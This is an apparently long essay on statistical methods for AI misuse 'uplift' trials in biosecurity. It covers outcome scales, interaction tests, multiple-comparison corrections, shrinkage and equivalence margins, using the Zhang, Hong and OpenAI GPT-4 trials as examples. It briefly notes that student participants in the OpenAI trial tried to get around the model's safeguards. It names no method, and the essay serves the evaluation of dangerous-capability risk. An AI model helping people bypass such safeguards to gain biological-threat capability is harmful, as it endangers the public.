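In the earlier example where everyone hands in the answer of an AI that scores 70 alone, novices gain 50 points and experts gain 10, because

gain = 70 − the person's own unaided score.

Someone who would have scored 80 alone loses 10 by copying the AI's answer. If a random half of each group copies the answer and the other half ignores it, the average gain falls to 25 for novices and 5 for experts. The weakest participants still gain most because their lower unaided scores are subtracted from the same AI score, even though nobody is better than anyone else at using AI.

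Both groups finish at the same score here and novices start lower, so novices gain more on any order-preserving scale. The 40-point difference in gains is the gap between the groups without AI, and it would still be 40 points if a better model scored 95. Researchers could have measured that gap from the control arm alone, and the AI arm adds only the information that people copy the model's output.

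Running the AI alone on the tasks helps to predict who will gain more, and it also helps to detect copying. Teams should grade the AI's answers in the same way as the participants' and publish its score next to theirs. If both groups in the AI arm score close to the AI alone, copying is a likely explanation.

Zhang and colleagues collected such scores. On a set of molecular biology questions, models working alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another set, LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. About 80% of the AI-assisted novices asked a model for a direct answer at least once, but 83% also reported checking something a model had told them. These novices evidently did more than paste in the best available answer, though pasting it in would often have raised their scores.

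People who copy an AI's answer can still gain real capability. Suppose the task is to write a program that breaks into a computer, and the AI's program works. A novice who runs it has broken in, whether or not they understand how. A risk assessment should then count all 50 points.

A novice who copies a good written plan for laboratory work may still be unable to carry it out or to notice when a cell culture becomes contaminated. If a copied answer would not work outside the trial without further skill, novices' larger gain on the written test is weak evidence of who could do the laboratory work.

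### An odds ratio that looks like a multiple

The best-known number from the trial by Zhang and colleagues shows how a scale can cause confusion even when no groups are compared. The trial's ten non-scientists alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, while each of the 47 technical participants worked in one randomly assigned arm, usually on a single task.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In the results section they call the same interval an odds-ratio interval, and report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A short calculation shows which reading fits:

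- If 4.16 is a ratio of success rates, accuracy with AI should be 5% × 4.16, or about 21%.
- If it is an odds ratio, the odds should rise from 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 to 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%.

The second reading fits the reported accuracy, so novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, rather than more than four times. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the confidence interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times.

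The correction is small because accuracy was low in both arms. According to the tutorial *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, the risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal when events are rare and diverge as events become more common. In one of its examples, 75% of patients return to hospital after one procedure and 50% after another, so the risk ratio is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 3.

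Comparisons between novices and experts are especially easy to misread, because experts usually start with much higher success rates. An odds ratio of 4.16 would take experts from 40% to about 73%, which is 1.8 times as many successes. A reader who compared "4.16 times" from a novice trial with "1.8 times" from an expert trial would think novices gained far more, although the odds ratios were identical.

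The outcome scale also affects which tasks appear to benefit most from AI. Novices' scores in the trial rose from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and from 5.1% to 27.7% on questions about troubleshooting work with viruses. The gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is larger in percentage points (31 against 23), but the gain on the troubleshooting questions is larger as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

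### Matching the scale to the claim

Absolute differences are the best-supported scale for decisions about harm. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, call variation in treatment effects "fundamentally a scale dependent concept". They recommend that doctors interpret effects as differences in absolute risk, because a treatment's benefit to a patient has to outweigh its harms.

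In a stroke example from *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023), blood-pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke over five years by 40% in both mild-risk and moderate-risk patients. But the absolute reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group and 8 points in the moderate-risk group. Doctors would have to treat about 167 mild-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 moderate-risk patients.

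The same reasoning applies to misuse. In the example with success rates of 5% and 40%, AI adds 120 capable people per thousand novices and 320 per thousand experts. The novices' ratio of 3.4 does not measure the number of people added.

Supporters of ratios argue that they vary less between populations. If so, a researcher can apply the ratio from one trial to people who start at a different level. *Relative risk reduction* reports that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, describes relative measures as more consistent across trials. But Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) point out in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that the usual assumption of a constant ratio has no theoretical basis. In their model, patients at moderate risk gain most.

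Colnet and colleagues argue that the absolute difference is easier to apply to a new population than a ratio. To adjust the difference, researchers need to account only for traits that change the effect and are more common or less common in the new population than in the trial. To adjust a ratio, they generally also have to account for traits that predict the outcome without changing the effect. The absolute difference can still vary, as it does in the stroke example.

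Ratios of success can also imply impossible results, because a probability cannot exceed 1, as *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* emphasises. For example, multiplying the experts' 40% by the novices' ratio of 3.4 would give 136%. Ratios favour whoever starts lower, too, as with the consultants' percentage gains at Boston Consulting Group.

Counting failures instead of successes avoids the impossible figure. Colnet and colleagues analyse a model, inspired by Russian roulette, in which a treatment that makes an event more likely acts on people who would not otherwise have experienced it. When the event is success at a task, those are the people who would have failed without AI. If AI enabled the same share of them to succeed in every group, the ratio of failure rates with and without AI would be the same across groups. Too few AI trials include experts to show whether it is.

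Odds ratios never produce impossible probabilities, but the overall odds ratio is not generally the average of the odds ratios in each group. In the example, the odds ratio is 3.9 for both novices and experts. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the overall success rate rises from 22.5% to 44.5%, an odds ratio of about 2.8. Two trials could therefore report different overall odds ratios only because one recruited a wider mix of people. Absolute differences do average across groups, so the overall gain of 22 points is the average of the two groups' gains of 12 and 32 points.

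Claims about skill need another scale. Statisticians often assume that a person succeeds when their hidden level of ability, plus luck, passes some threshold. Unaided novices are so far below the threshold that a boost in ability lifts few of them over it, while the same boost lifts many more experts, who start closer. In logistic regression, the most common version of this model, equal odds ratios mean that AI gave both groups an equal boost. For tests with many questions, item-response models estimate each person's ability while allowing for how hard the questions are.

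Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data to show how far this scale can differ from the others. A mentoring programme cuts the quit rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop is larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers as a ratio and on the hidden scale, which here represents job dissatisfaction. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible now should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the conditions that drive them to quit to be temporary, it might do better to mentor the remote workers.

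Academic fields disagree about which scale to interpret by default. Rohrer and Arslan suggest that psychologists would tend to interpret the hidden scale, and quote an editorial in the *American Sociological Review* that tells authors not to. The hidden scale depends on an assumed curve, and finding equal effects on it doesn't make the other scales wrong. Copying from the AI also undermines the hidden scale, because the AI's ability would be counted as the participants' own.

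Even a correct ability scale would not show how AI helps. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who train more if they get a free race entry early, and also if they run with a friend. A friend adds one training run a week for everybody, but that extra run cuts race time by five minutes for those who would otherwise train little and by one minute for those who would already train more. AI could likewise give novices and experts the same amount of new information, with less effect on the experts, who already know a lot.

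For most trials about misuse, the difference in success rates is the best main scale, because harm depends on how many people can succeed. If a team scores work from 0 to 100, 10 points near the bottom may matter much less for harm than 10 points near the threshold for a working result.

### What to report

A team should register one main scale and its reason for choosing it, and publish the result for each group in each arm. Readers can calculate any other measure from those four numbers. Kent and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute and relative effects, and Rohrer and Arslan would add any other scale that researchers can justify or that readers will expect. Each version of the interaction needs its own confidence interval. For scores, the team should also repeat the analysis under one or two plausible rescalings.

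If the lines clearly cross in either plot, or if every defensible scale favours the same group, the team can write that this group gained more. If the scales disagree, the team should name the scale in the same sentence as the claim. For the example at the start of this section, an accurate summary would be: "AI raised success rates by 12 percentage points among novices (from 5% to 17%) and by 32 points among experts (from 40% to 72%). The odds ratio was 3.9 in both groups."

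## Testing whether two groups really differ

After choosing a scale, a team has to check whether the difference in gains between its groups is larger than chance would often produce. The correct check is a single test of the interaction. Many researchers instead test each group separately and compare the two p-values, which can suggest a difference that the data don't support.

### The interaction test

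The regression for two groups has the same form as the earlier one for pretest scores:

score = a + b × AI + c × expert + d × (AI × expert),

where expert is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. In the invented trial where novices go from 20 to 45 points and experts from 60 to 70, the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Mean score of novices without AI | 20 |
| b | Effect of AI on novices | 25 |
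| c | Experts' lead over novices without AI | 40 |
| d | Effect on experts minus effect on novices | −15 |

The effect on experts is b + d, or 10 points. The interaction test checks whether d is further from zero than it would usually be by chance. With 100 participants, d has a standard error of 8, as calculated earlier. It is therefore 1.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.06.

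The coefficient b is the effect of AI on novices, though readers often mistake it for the average effect. Leaving c out of the regression is a worse mistake. Unaided novices and experts then get the same fitted score, and the 40-point gap between them is added to d. In this example, d would change from −15 to +25, so experts would seem to gain more than novices.

If the outcome is success or failure, a linear regression gives d in percentage points, and a logistic regression gives d as the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios. In the earlier example, where success rates rise from 5% to 17% in one group and from 40% to 72% in the other, d is 20 percentage points in the linear regression and almost zero in the logistic one. The team should run the regression that matches the scale it registered.

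### Why two separate tests mislead

Suppose the team in the invented trial also tests each group by itself:

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on novices | 25 | 5.7 | below 0.001 |
| Effect on experts | 10 | 5.7 | 0.08 |
| Difference between the effects | 15 | 8.0 | 0.06 |

Only the third test compares the groups, and its result is just short of significance. The experts' result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 21, so it does not show that they gained nothing. A researcher who ran only the first two tests might still write that AI helped novices but not experts.

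Gelman and Stern (2006) named the error in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a blog post with almost the same title, Gelman uses the same two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is far from significant, but the difference between them is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

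The problem also arises when p-values are far from the 0.05 cutoff. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 from two identical experiments. Most researchers would dismiss the first and call the second strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, and the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.28.

A trial can easily find a significant effect in only one of two groups even when AI helps both equally. If each group's test has 50% power, this happens half of the time. At 80% power, it still happens 32% of the time.

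The opposite mistake is to conclude that two groups gain equally because both gains are significant. If the standard errors in the table were 5 instead of 5.7, both groups' gains would be significant, but so would the difference between them (p = 0.03). Their 95% confidence intervals would still overlap (15 to 35 for novices and 0 to 20 for experts), so overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference.

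Researchers often compare p-values in this way. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviews 513 articles from five leading journals. The mistake was possible in 157 of them. Researchers compared p-values in 79 of those articles and tested the interaction in the other 78.

### An example from the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether non-verbal reasoning predicted success at keeping human cells alive. In the internet arm, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.95 times the odds of success (p = 0.020). In the AI arm, the odds ratio was 1.84 (p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are nearly the same, and the interaction test, which compares them directly, gives a p-value of 0.90. The difference between the two arms' p-values is therefore not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability matter less.

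These figures compare how much reasoning ability helps in each arm, whereas the earlier examples compared how much AI helps each group of people. The interaction is the same either way. In the invented trial, experts lead by 25 points with AI and 40 without it, so the difference is again −15.

Readers can often check such a claim themselves when researchers publish only separate results. For odds ratios, the calculation uses natural logarithms:

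- The standard error of each log odds ratio is the distance between the logs of its 95% confidence limits, divided by 3.92. The limits are 1.11 and 3.44 in the internet arm and 0.94 and 3.62 in the AI arm, which gives 0.29 and 0.34.
- The standard error of the difference is √(0.29² + 0.34²) = 0.45.
- The difference is ln 1.84 − ln 1.95 = −0.06, or 0.13 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.90.

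This reproduces the published result and the interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios. The interval runs from 0.39 to 2.27, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible. One weakness is that only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably didn't change their reasoning ability, but it could have affected who stayed long enough to take the test.

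### The OpenAI trial of 2024

The trial described earlier, which OpenAI published in January 2024, had 25 people in each of the four groups needed for a subgroup claim (experts and students, with and without GPT-4). The experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course.

Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each participant attempted all five in a random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used AI scored the written answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained the key steps) and completeness (whether they contained the necessary details).

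| Average gain from GPT-4 | Experts | Students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. The company also found no clear effect on the originality of answers, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks. The number of people who scored at least 8 for accuracy did not differ significantly either.

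The uncertainty in the accuracy difference depends on how much participants' average scores varied. The earlier calculation for this trial assumed a standard deviation of 2 points. OpenAI writes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. If this refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard deviation must have been below about 1.9 points for a one-sided test with 25 people per arm to be significant.

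| Assumed standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.63 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points | −0.9 to 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 points | −0.5 to 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 points | −0.2 to 1.4 | 0.12 |

The difference would be significant only if the standard deviation of the five-task average were below 0.8 points, which seems unlikely. If scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the average would have a standard deviation of 1.3. The trial therefore provides little evidence that experts gain more than students.

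The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nevertheless read the results as showing that experts "really do seem to be helped", while non-experts were less of a worry because few of them reached high scores. The claim about experts is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they gained more than students. Marcus also noted that experts with AI did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task. If the more capable ones happened to be in the AI arm, they would tend to raise its scores on all five, so the chance of such a run is higher than 1 in 32.

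Only the experts had the research version of GPT-4, which answered dangerous questions directly, so a larger trial with the same design still could not have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of the model. OpenAI would have needed to give some experts the standard model or some students the research version.

It is hard to guess how much the model mattered. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also observed that students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version differed in other ways too, such as writing longer lists and giving more numbers. But about half of the students used chatbots daily outside the trial and very few of the experts did, which may have favoured the students.

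OpenAI said it drew no strong conclusions from the comparison because the students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had intended and so did not represent undergraduates well. The difference in models was an even better reason for caution.

### Correcting for many tests

OpenAI tested each outcome on each task in each group and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests. If all five outcomes, five tasks and two groups count, there were 50 tests and the cutoff was 0.001. Assuming single-task scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a gain on one task would have to be more than 2 points to be significant.

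According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, public criticism focused mainly on this correction. Marcus argued that the trial's obvious question was whether AI makes people more accurate, and that a single test of this needs no correction. He is right if the researchers chose total accuracy as their main outcome in advance, but if they chose it afterwards because it was significant, the correction is still necessary. OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to avoid a very strict cutoff. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between experts and students, which is not significant even without a correction.

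Hong and colleagues tested each laboratory task separately and did not correct for multiple comparisons, because each task measured a distinct skill. This is defensible if they report every task and make a separate claim about each, but it would not be defensible to run five tests and base a general claim about AI on the best result.

Registering very few modifiers, as Rothwell and Peto advise, also preserves power. A Bonferroni correction for five modifiers lowers the significance cutoff to 0.01, which reduces the power to detect the interaction in the invented trial of 100 people from 47% to 24%.

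If a team has good reasons to test several modifiers, Holm's method is better than Bonferroni's. It gives the same protection against even one false positive, and it rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's method would and sometimes more. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

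False-discovery methods limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results, usually to 5%, but allow a greater risk of at least one false positive. In the most common version, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates a cutoff for each by multiplying 0.05 by its rank and dividing by the number of tests. The largest p-value that is within its cutoff counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. The table applies the three methods to five invented interaction tests.

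| Modifier | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | False-discovery cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest score | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chatbot experience | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Degree | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Coding experience | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One interaction is significant under Bonferroni's method, two under Holm's and four under the false-discovery method. The false-discovery method suits a search for interactions to follow up, but Holm's is safer for a claim about who gains most.

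None of these methods makes the estimates more accurate. A stricter cutoff makes the results that pass more exaggerated. In the invented trial, an interaction has to reach 20.6 points to be significant at the 0.01 level, although the true difference is 15.

### Pulling group estimates towards the average

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, recommend changing the estimates instead of the significance cutoff. They argue that differences between groups are rarely exactly zero, so researchers should worry more about getting the direction or size wrong. They propose a hierarchical model, in which the groups' true effects are draws from a common distribution. Each group's estimate then moves towards the average, with noisier estimates moving further, a process called shrinkage or partial pooling.

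Suppose a trial of 205 people includes four kinds of participant, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The model assumes that the groups' true effects follow a bell curve around an unknown average, with a standard deviation τ of 6 points. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average by multiplying the distance between them by τ²/(τ² + SE²), where SE is the estimate's standard error. The same multiplier shrank an interaction towards zero earlier.

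| Group | People | Raw effect | Standard error | Share of distance kept | Shrunken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 18 | 4 | 69% | 16.8 |
| Hobbyists | 64 | 20 | 5 | 59% | 17.5 |
| Technicians | 25 | 12 | 8 | 36% | 13.3 |
| Working biologists | 16 | −7 | 10 | 26% | 8.5 |

The model estimates the average effect as 14.0 points, giving more weight to the more precise groups. The biologists' raw effect of −7 points is 21 points below that. The model keeps 26% of this distance, so their shrunken effect is 8.5 points, about 5.5 below the average. The raw effect suggested that AI harmed biologists, but the shrunken estimate suggests that it helps them, though somewhat less than it helps others. Their 95% interval, originally −27 to 13 points, becomes about −3 to 20.

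The result depends heavily on τ. With τ = 3 the biologists' estimate would be 13.4, and with τ = 12 it would be 0.9. The model also assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the researchers had no reason to expect any particular group to gain more than another. That is doubtful here, because biologists have more expertise than students, which could plausibly affect how much they gain. One remedy is to include pretest skill in the model, so that each group's estimate moves towards the effect expected at its level of skill instead of the overall average.

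Data from many groups can help to estimate τ, but Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* that data from only a few groups can't do so reliably. They consider basing the prior on the effect that the trial was designed to detect. If that effect is 20 points, one such prior implies a median difference of about 10 points between two groups and a 5% chance of a difference above 62. This prior allows for very large differences but treats small ones as more likely.

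Wolbers and colleagues apply several priors to a trial of 1,202 lymphoma patients. The new treatment cut the rate of progression or death by about a third overall, but the estimate for the low-risk group was a 17% increase. After shrinkage, every version of the model estimated that low-risk patients benefited too, with reductions from 11% to 32%. We don't know which estimate is closest to the truth, but the evidence of harm was weak because the low-risk group had only 40 progressions or deaths.

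Simulations give a clearer test because the true effects are known. Gelman and colleagues simulated coaching programmes in eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Comparing every pair of schools in the conventional way produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With a hierarchical model, the figures were 5% and 89%, but the model detected fewer differences.

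Shrinkage can also hide a group that really is different. In one set of simulations by Wolbers and colleagues, a drug worked for everyone except one group, which made up 30% of patients. Shrinkage picked out this group as the worst in 63% to 67% of the simulations, compared with 51% for the raw estimates. But it also overestimated the drug's effect in that group, and the group's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 73% to 93% of the time. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) reports that priors that favour small differences work poorly when the real differences are large, while priors that favour no particular size fail when the differences are small. Estimating the spread of the differences from the data, with a loose prior on that spread, worked best across the whole range.

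Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across tasks rather than types of participant. The completion rate for the core laboratory sequence was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, but their statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 because it drew on results from all five tasks. Pooling this way is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with each task. That assumption is questionable because the AI models often gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task.

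A team that registered a comparison between novices and experts should report the unshrunken interaction and its interval before any shrunken version. A shrunken estimate is more useful as the main result when a team explores many groups without a strong reason to single out any of them. In misuse research, the team should also publish the raw estimate for any group that seems to gain an unusual amount, because shrinkage could understate a real danger.

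## Reading a finding of no difference or no uplift in a group

Most small trials that compare gains between groups will not find a significant difference. This does not show that AI helps both groups equally, and a non-significant gain in one group does not show that AI does nothing for that group, because a trial that is too small will usually produce a large p-value even when there is a real effect. The two claims are also different. If AI adds 20 points for both novices and experts, its effects are equal but not zero, whereas if it helps only novices, its effect on experts is zero and the effects are unequal.

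### Absence of evidence

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they thought worthwhile. That is no higher than the test's false-positive rate, so the trial could barely tell a worthwhile difference from none. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

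Researchers often treat a non-significant finding as a sign of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake, while 4% to 8% explicitly said the study might have missed a real effect. Fitzgerald (2024) found a similar problem in economics. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading journals, and 36% to 63% of those estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was close to zero.

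### What the laboratory trial could have found

Hong and colleagues tested four possible effect modifiers in their trial of novices in a biology laboratory. They used only the cell task because too few people succeeded at the later ones. The second column of the table shows the factor by which AI's odds ratio changes for each standard deviation of the modifier, so a value of 1 means no change. The last column is calculated from the width of each interval.

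| Modifier | Multiplies AI's odds ratio by (95% interval) | p-value | Factor needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 | 3.5 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| AI experience | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 | 3.6 |

Hong and colleagues accurately write that they "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects", but this does not show that AI helped all the novices about equally. If one person's biology experience is one standard deviation below the average and another's is one standard deviation above, the interval is compatible with AI's odds ratio being anywhere from nearly nine times as large for the less experienced person to almost twice as large for the more experienced one.

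The trial's weakness is easier to see if we imagine splitting participants into equal halves by some trait. That makes four cells of about 38 people. The log odds of success in a cell of n people with success rate p have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). With the observed success rates of 55.3% and 68.8%:

- each internet cell contributes 1/(38 × 0.553 × 0.447) = 0.106
- each AI cell contributes 1/(38.5 × 0.688 × 0.312) = 0.121
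- the standard error of the interaction is √(2 × 0.106 + 2 × 0.121) = 0.67.

For 80% power, the true interaction must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as in the earlier sample-size formula. That is 1.89 on the log scale, so AI's odds ratio would have to be about 6.6 times as large in one half as in the other. For example, AI could raise the success rate from 55% to 87% in one half and lower it from 55% to just over 50% in the other. If the odds ratio were only twice as large in one half, the test would have about 18% power. Hong and colleagues used the whole scores, which is more efficient, but their tests could still reliably detect only very large differences.

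The test of biology experience is also limited because the trial recruited only novices. Their average experience score was below 5 out of 30, and about half of that came from handling pipettes. The median score on the survey's section about growing cells was zero. Someone who scored 25 out of 30 would be more than four standard deviations above the average, so even a precise estimate from these novices would be very weak evidence about experts.

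The timing of the measurements is a smaller concern. All four measures seem to have been taken after random assignment. Hong and colleagues assigned people to arms before the first session but collected their baseline surveys at the fifth, after about a week of work. Those surveys probably included the questions about biology and AI experience, since the background tables lack answers from two people in the AI arm, the same number who withdrew from it within 48 hours. The reasoning and YouTube measures also came after assignment. A week with a chatbot could change how people rate their experience with AI. The two arms reported similar biology experience, so any distortion there was probably small.

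### Showing that two groups gain about the same

A trial can show that any difference between two effects is too small to matter, though not that the effects are exactly equal. The team first has to decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter, which is called the equivalence margin.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, which is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

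Suppose a team decides that a difference of less than 10 points between novices' and experts' gains would not matter. Combining the equivalence test with the ordinary interaction test gives four possible conclusions:

| Estimated interaction | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2.9 to 6.9 | −3.9 to 7.9 | Gains are similar |
| 2 | 8 | −11.2 to 15.2 | −13.7 to 17.7 | Inconclusive |
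| 15 | 4 | 8.4 to 21.6 | 7.2 to 22.8 | Gains differ, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 6 | 2 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 2.1 to 9.9 | Gains differ, but not by enough to matter |

The top two rows have the same estimate, and neither is significantly different from zero, but only the first supports a claim of similarity. The invented trial of 100 people has a standard error of 8. Even if its estimate were zero, the 90% interval would run from −13 to 13, so the trial could never show similarity within a margin of 10 points.

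If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups' gains from AI. An 80% chance of showing that the gains are within 10 points of each other takes about 550 people if the true difference is zero, and about 800 if it is 3 points. A small trial is therefore even less suited to showing that groups gain about equally than to showing that they gain different amounts.

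Comparing more than two groups or studies is harder. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) tried an equivalence test for hidden effect modifiers and found that it had no power at conventional margins, probably because the samples were not independent. A team planning any test beyond the two-group one should simulate it first. The team can't use the ICEMAN credibility rating instead, because it doesn't cover claims that an effect is the same.

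### Why the margin has to come first

A team that chooses its margin after seeing the results can always claim equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, give the example of a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5. A margin of ±0.51 contains this interval, and a wide enough margin exists for any data. They argue that the margin must not depend on the results.

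In drug approval, registering a margin for how much worse a new drug may be before the trial starts has been neither always sufficient nor always necessary. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran showed that it was no more than 2 percentage points worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and similar events, which was the margin the researchers had set in advance. Advisers to the US drug regulator later judged that margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In a trial of inhaled insulin, the researchers had set no margin. The regulator still accepted that the drug was not meaningfully worse than its comparator, because insulin trials already had a standard margin of 0.4 points on a measure of blood sugar and the trial's confidence interval ended at 0.3.

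Uplift trials have no standard margin, so a team has to justify its own. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a better basis set the margin at the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for misuse research, because it gives smaller trials wider margins. In the trial of 100 people, the margin would be more than 20 points, which is larger than the average effect of AI.

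It is better to derive the margin from the consequences of uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters, for example, linked a fivefold uplift to a doubled likelihood of an outbreak. If a government considers a 25% rise in that likelihood the smallest worth acting on, and each doubling of uplift multiplies the likelihood by the same factor, the margin would be an uplift of about 1.7 times. Forecasts are a weak basis for a margin, but with this method readers can at least see the assumptions and criticise them.

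A team that forgot to set a margin can report the smallest margin its data would support, as *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) recommends for a related problem. For biology experience in the laboratory trial, that margin is a 2.6-fold change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation. Readers can then judge whether a change that large is negligible. I expect few would say it is, but the figure is useful only as a description, since every dataset yields one.

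### Putting a ceiling on one group's uplift

To claim that AI gives a group no meaningful uplift, a team only has to rule out large gains. The 95% upper bound is

estimated gain + 1.645 × standard error.

For the experts in the invented trial, who gained 10 points with a standard error of 5.7, the upper bound is about 19 points.

In the laboratory trial, completion of the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). This rules out both the gain of about 22 points that the organisers had planned for and the 15 points that forecasters had expected (from 12% to 27%). Both predictions also implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial does not rule that out, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.6. A doubling is still possible without a large gain in percentage points because far fewer novices succeeded without AI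 than anyone expected.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the results as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". Readers can judge what "large" means from the range it gives for an average novice's uplift, which is 0.69 to 2.4 times.

**When nobody succeeds.** If nobody in a group completes the task, the usual standard error is zero and the formula above fails. The upper bound is instead the highest success rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. If m people with AI all fail and the true rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 0.05 gives

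p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m.

| People with AI, none successful | 95% upper bound on their success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Uplift in percentage points can't exceed the success rate with AI, so the upper limit on that rate is also an upper limit on uplift, whatever happened in the control group. The ratio of the two groups' success rates has no upper limit if the control group also had no successes, because its true success rate could be one in a million or lower. Ruling out a gain of one in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a million novices, would take about 3,000 novices with AI and no successes among them.

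These ceilings also hold only if the trial could have detected useful help. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that poorly run trials make treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false claim of success in a trial meant to show similarity, but not in one meant to find a difference. An uplift trial could have this problem if participants barely used the AI, or if the time limit was too short for anyone to finish.

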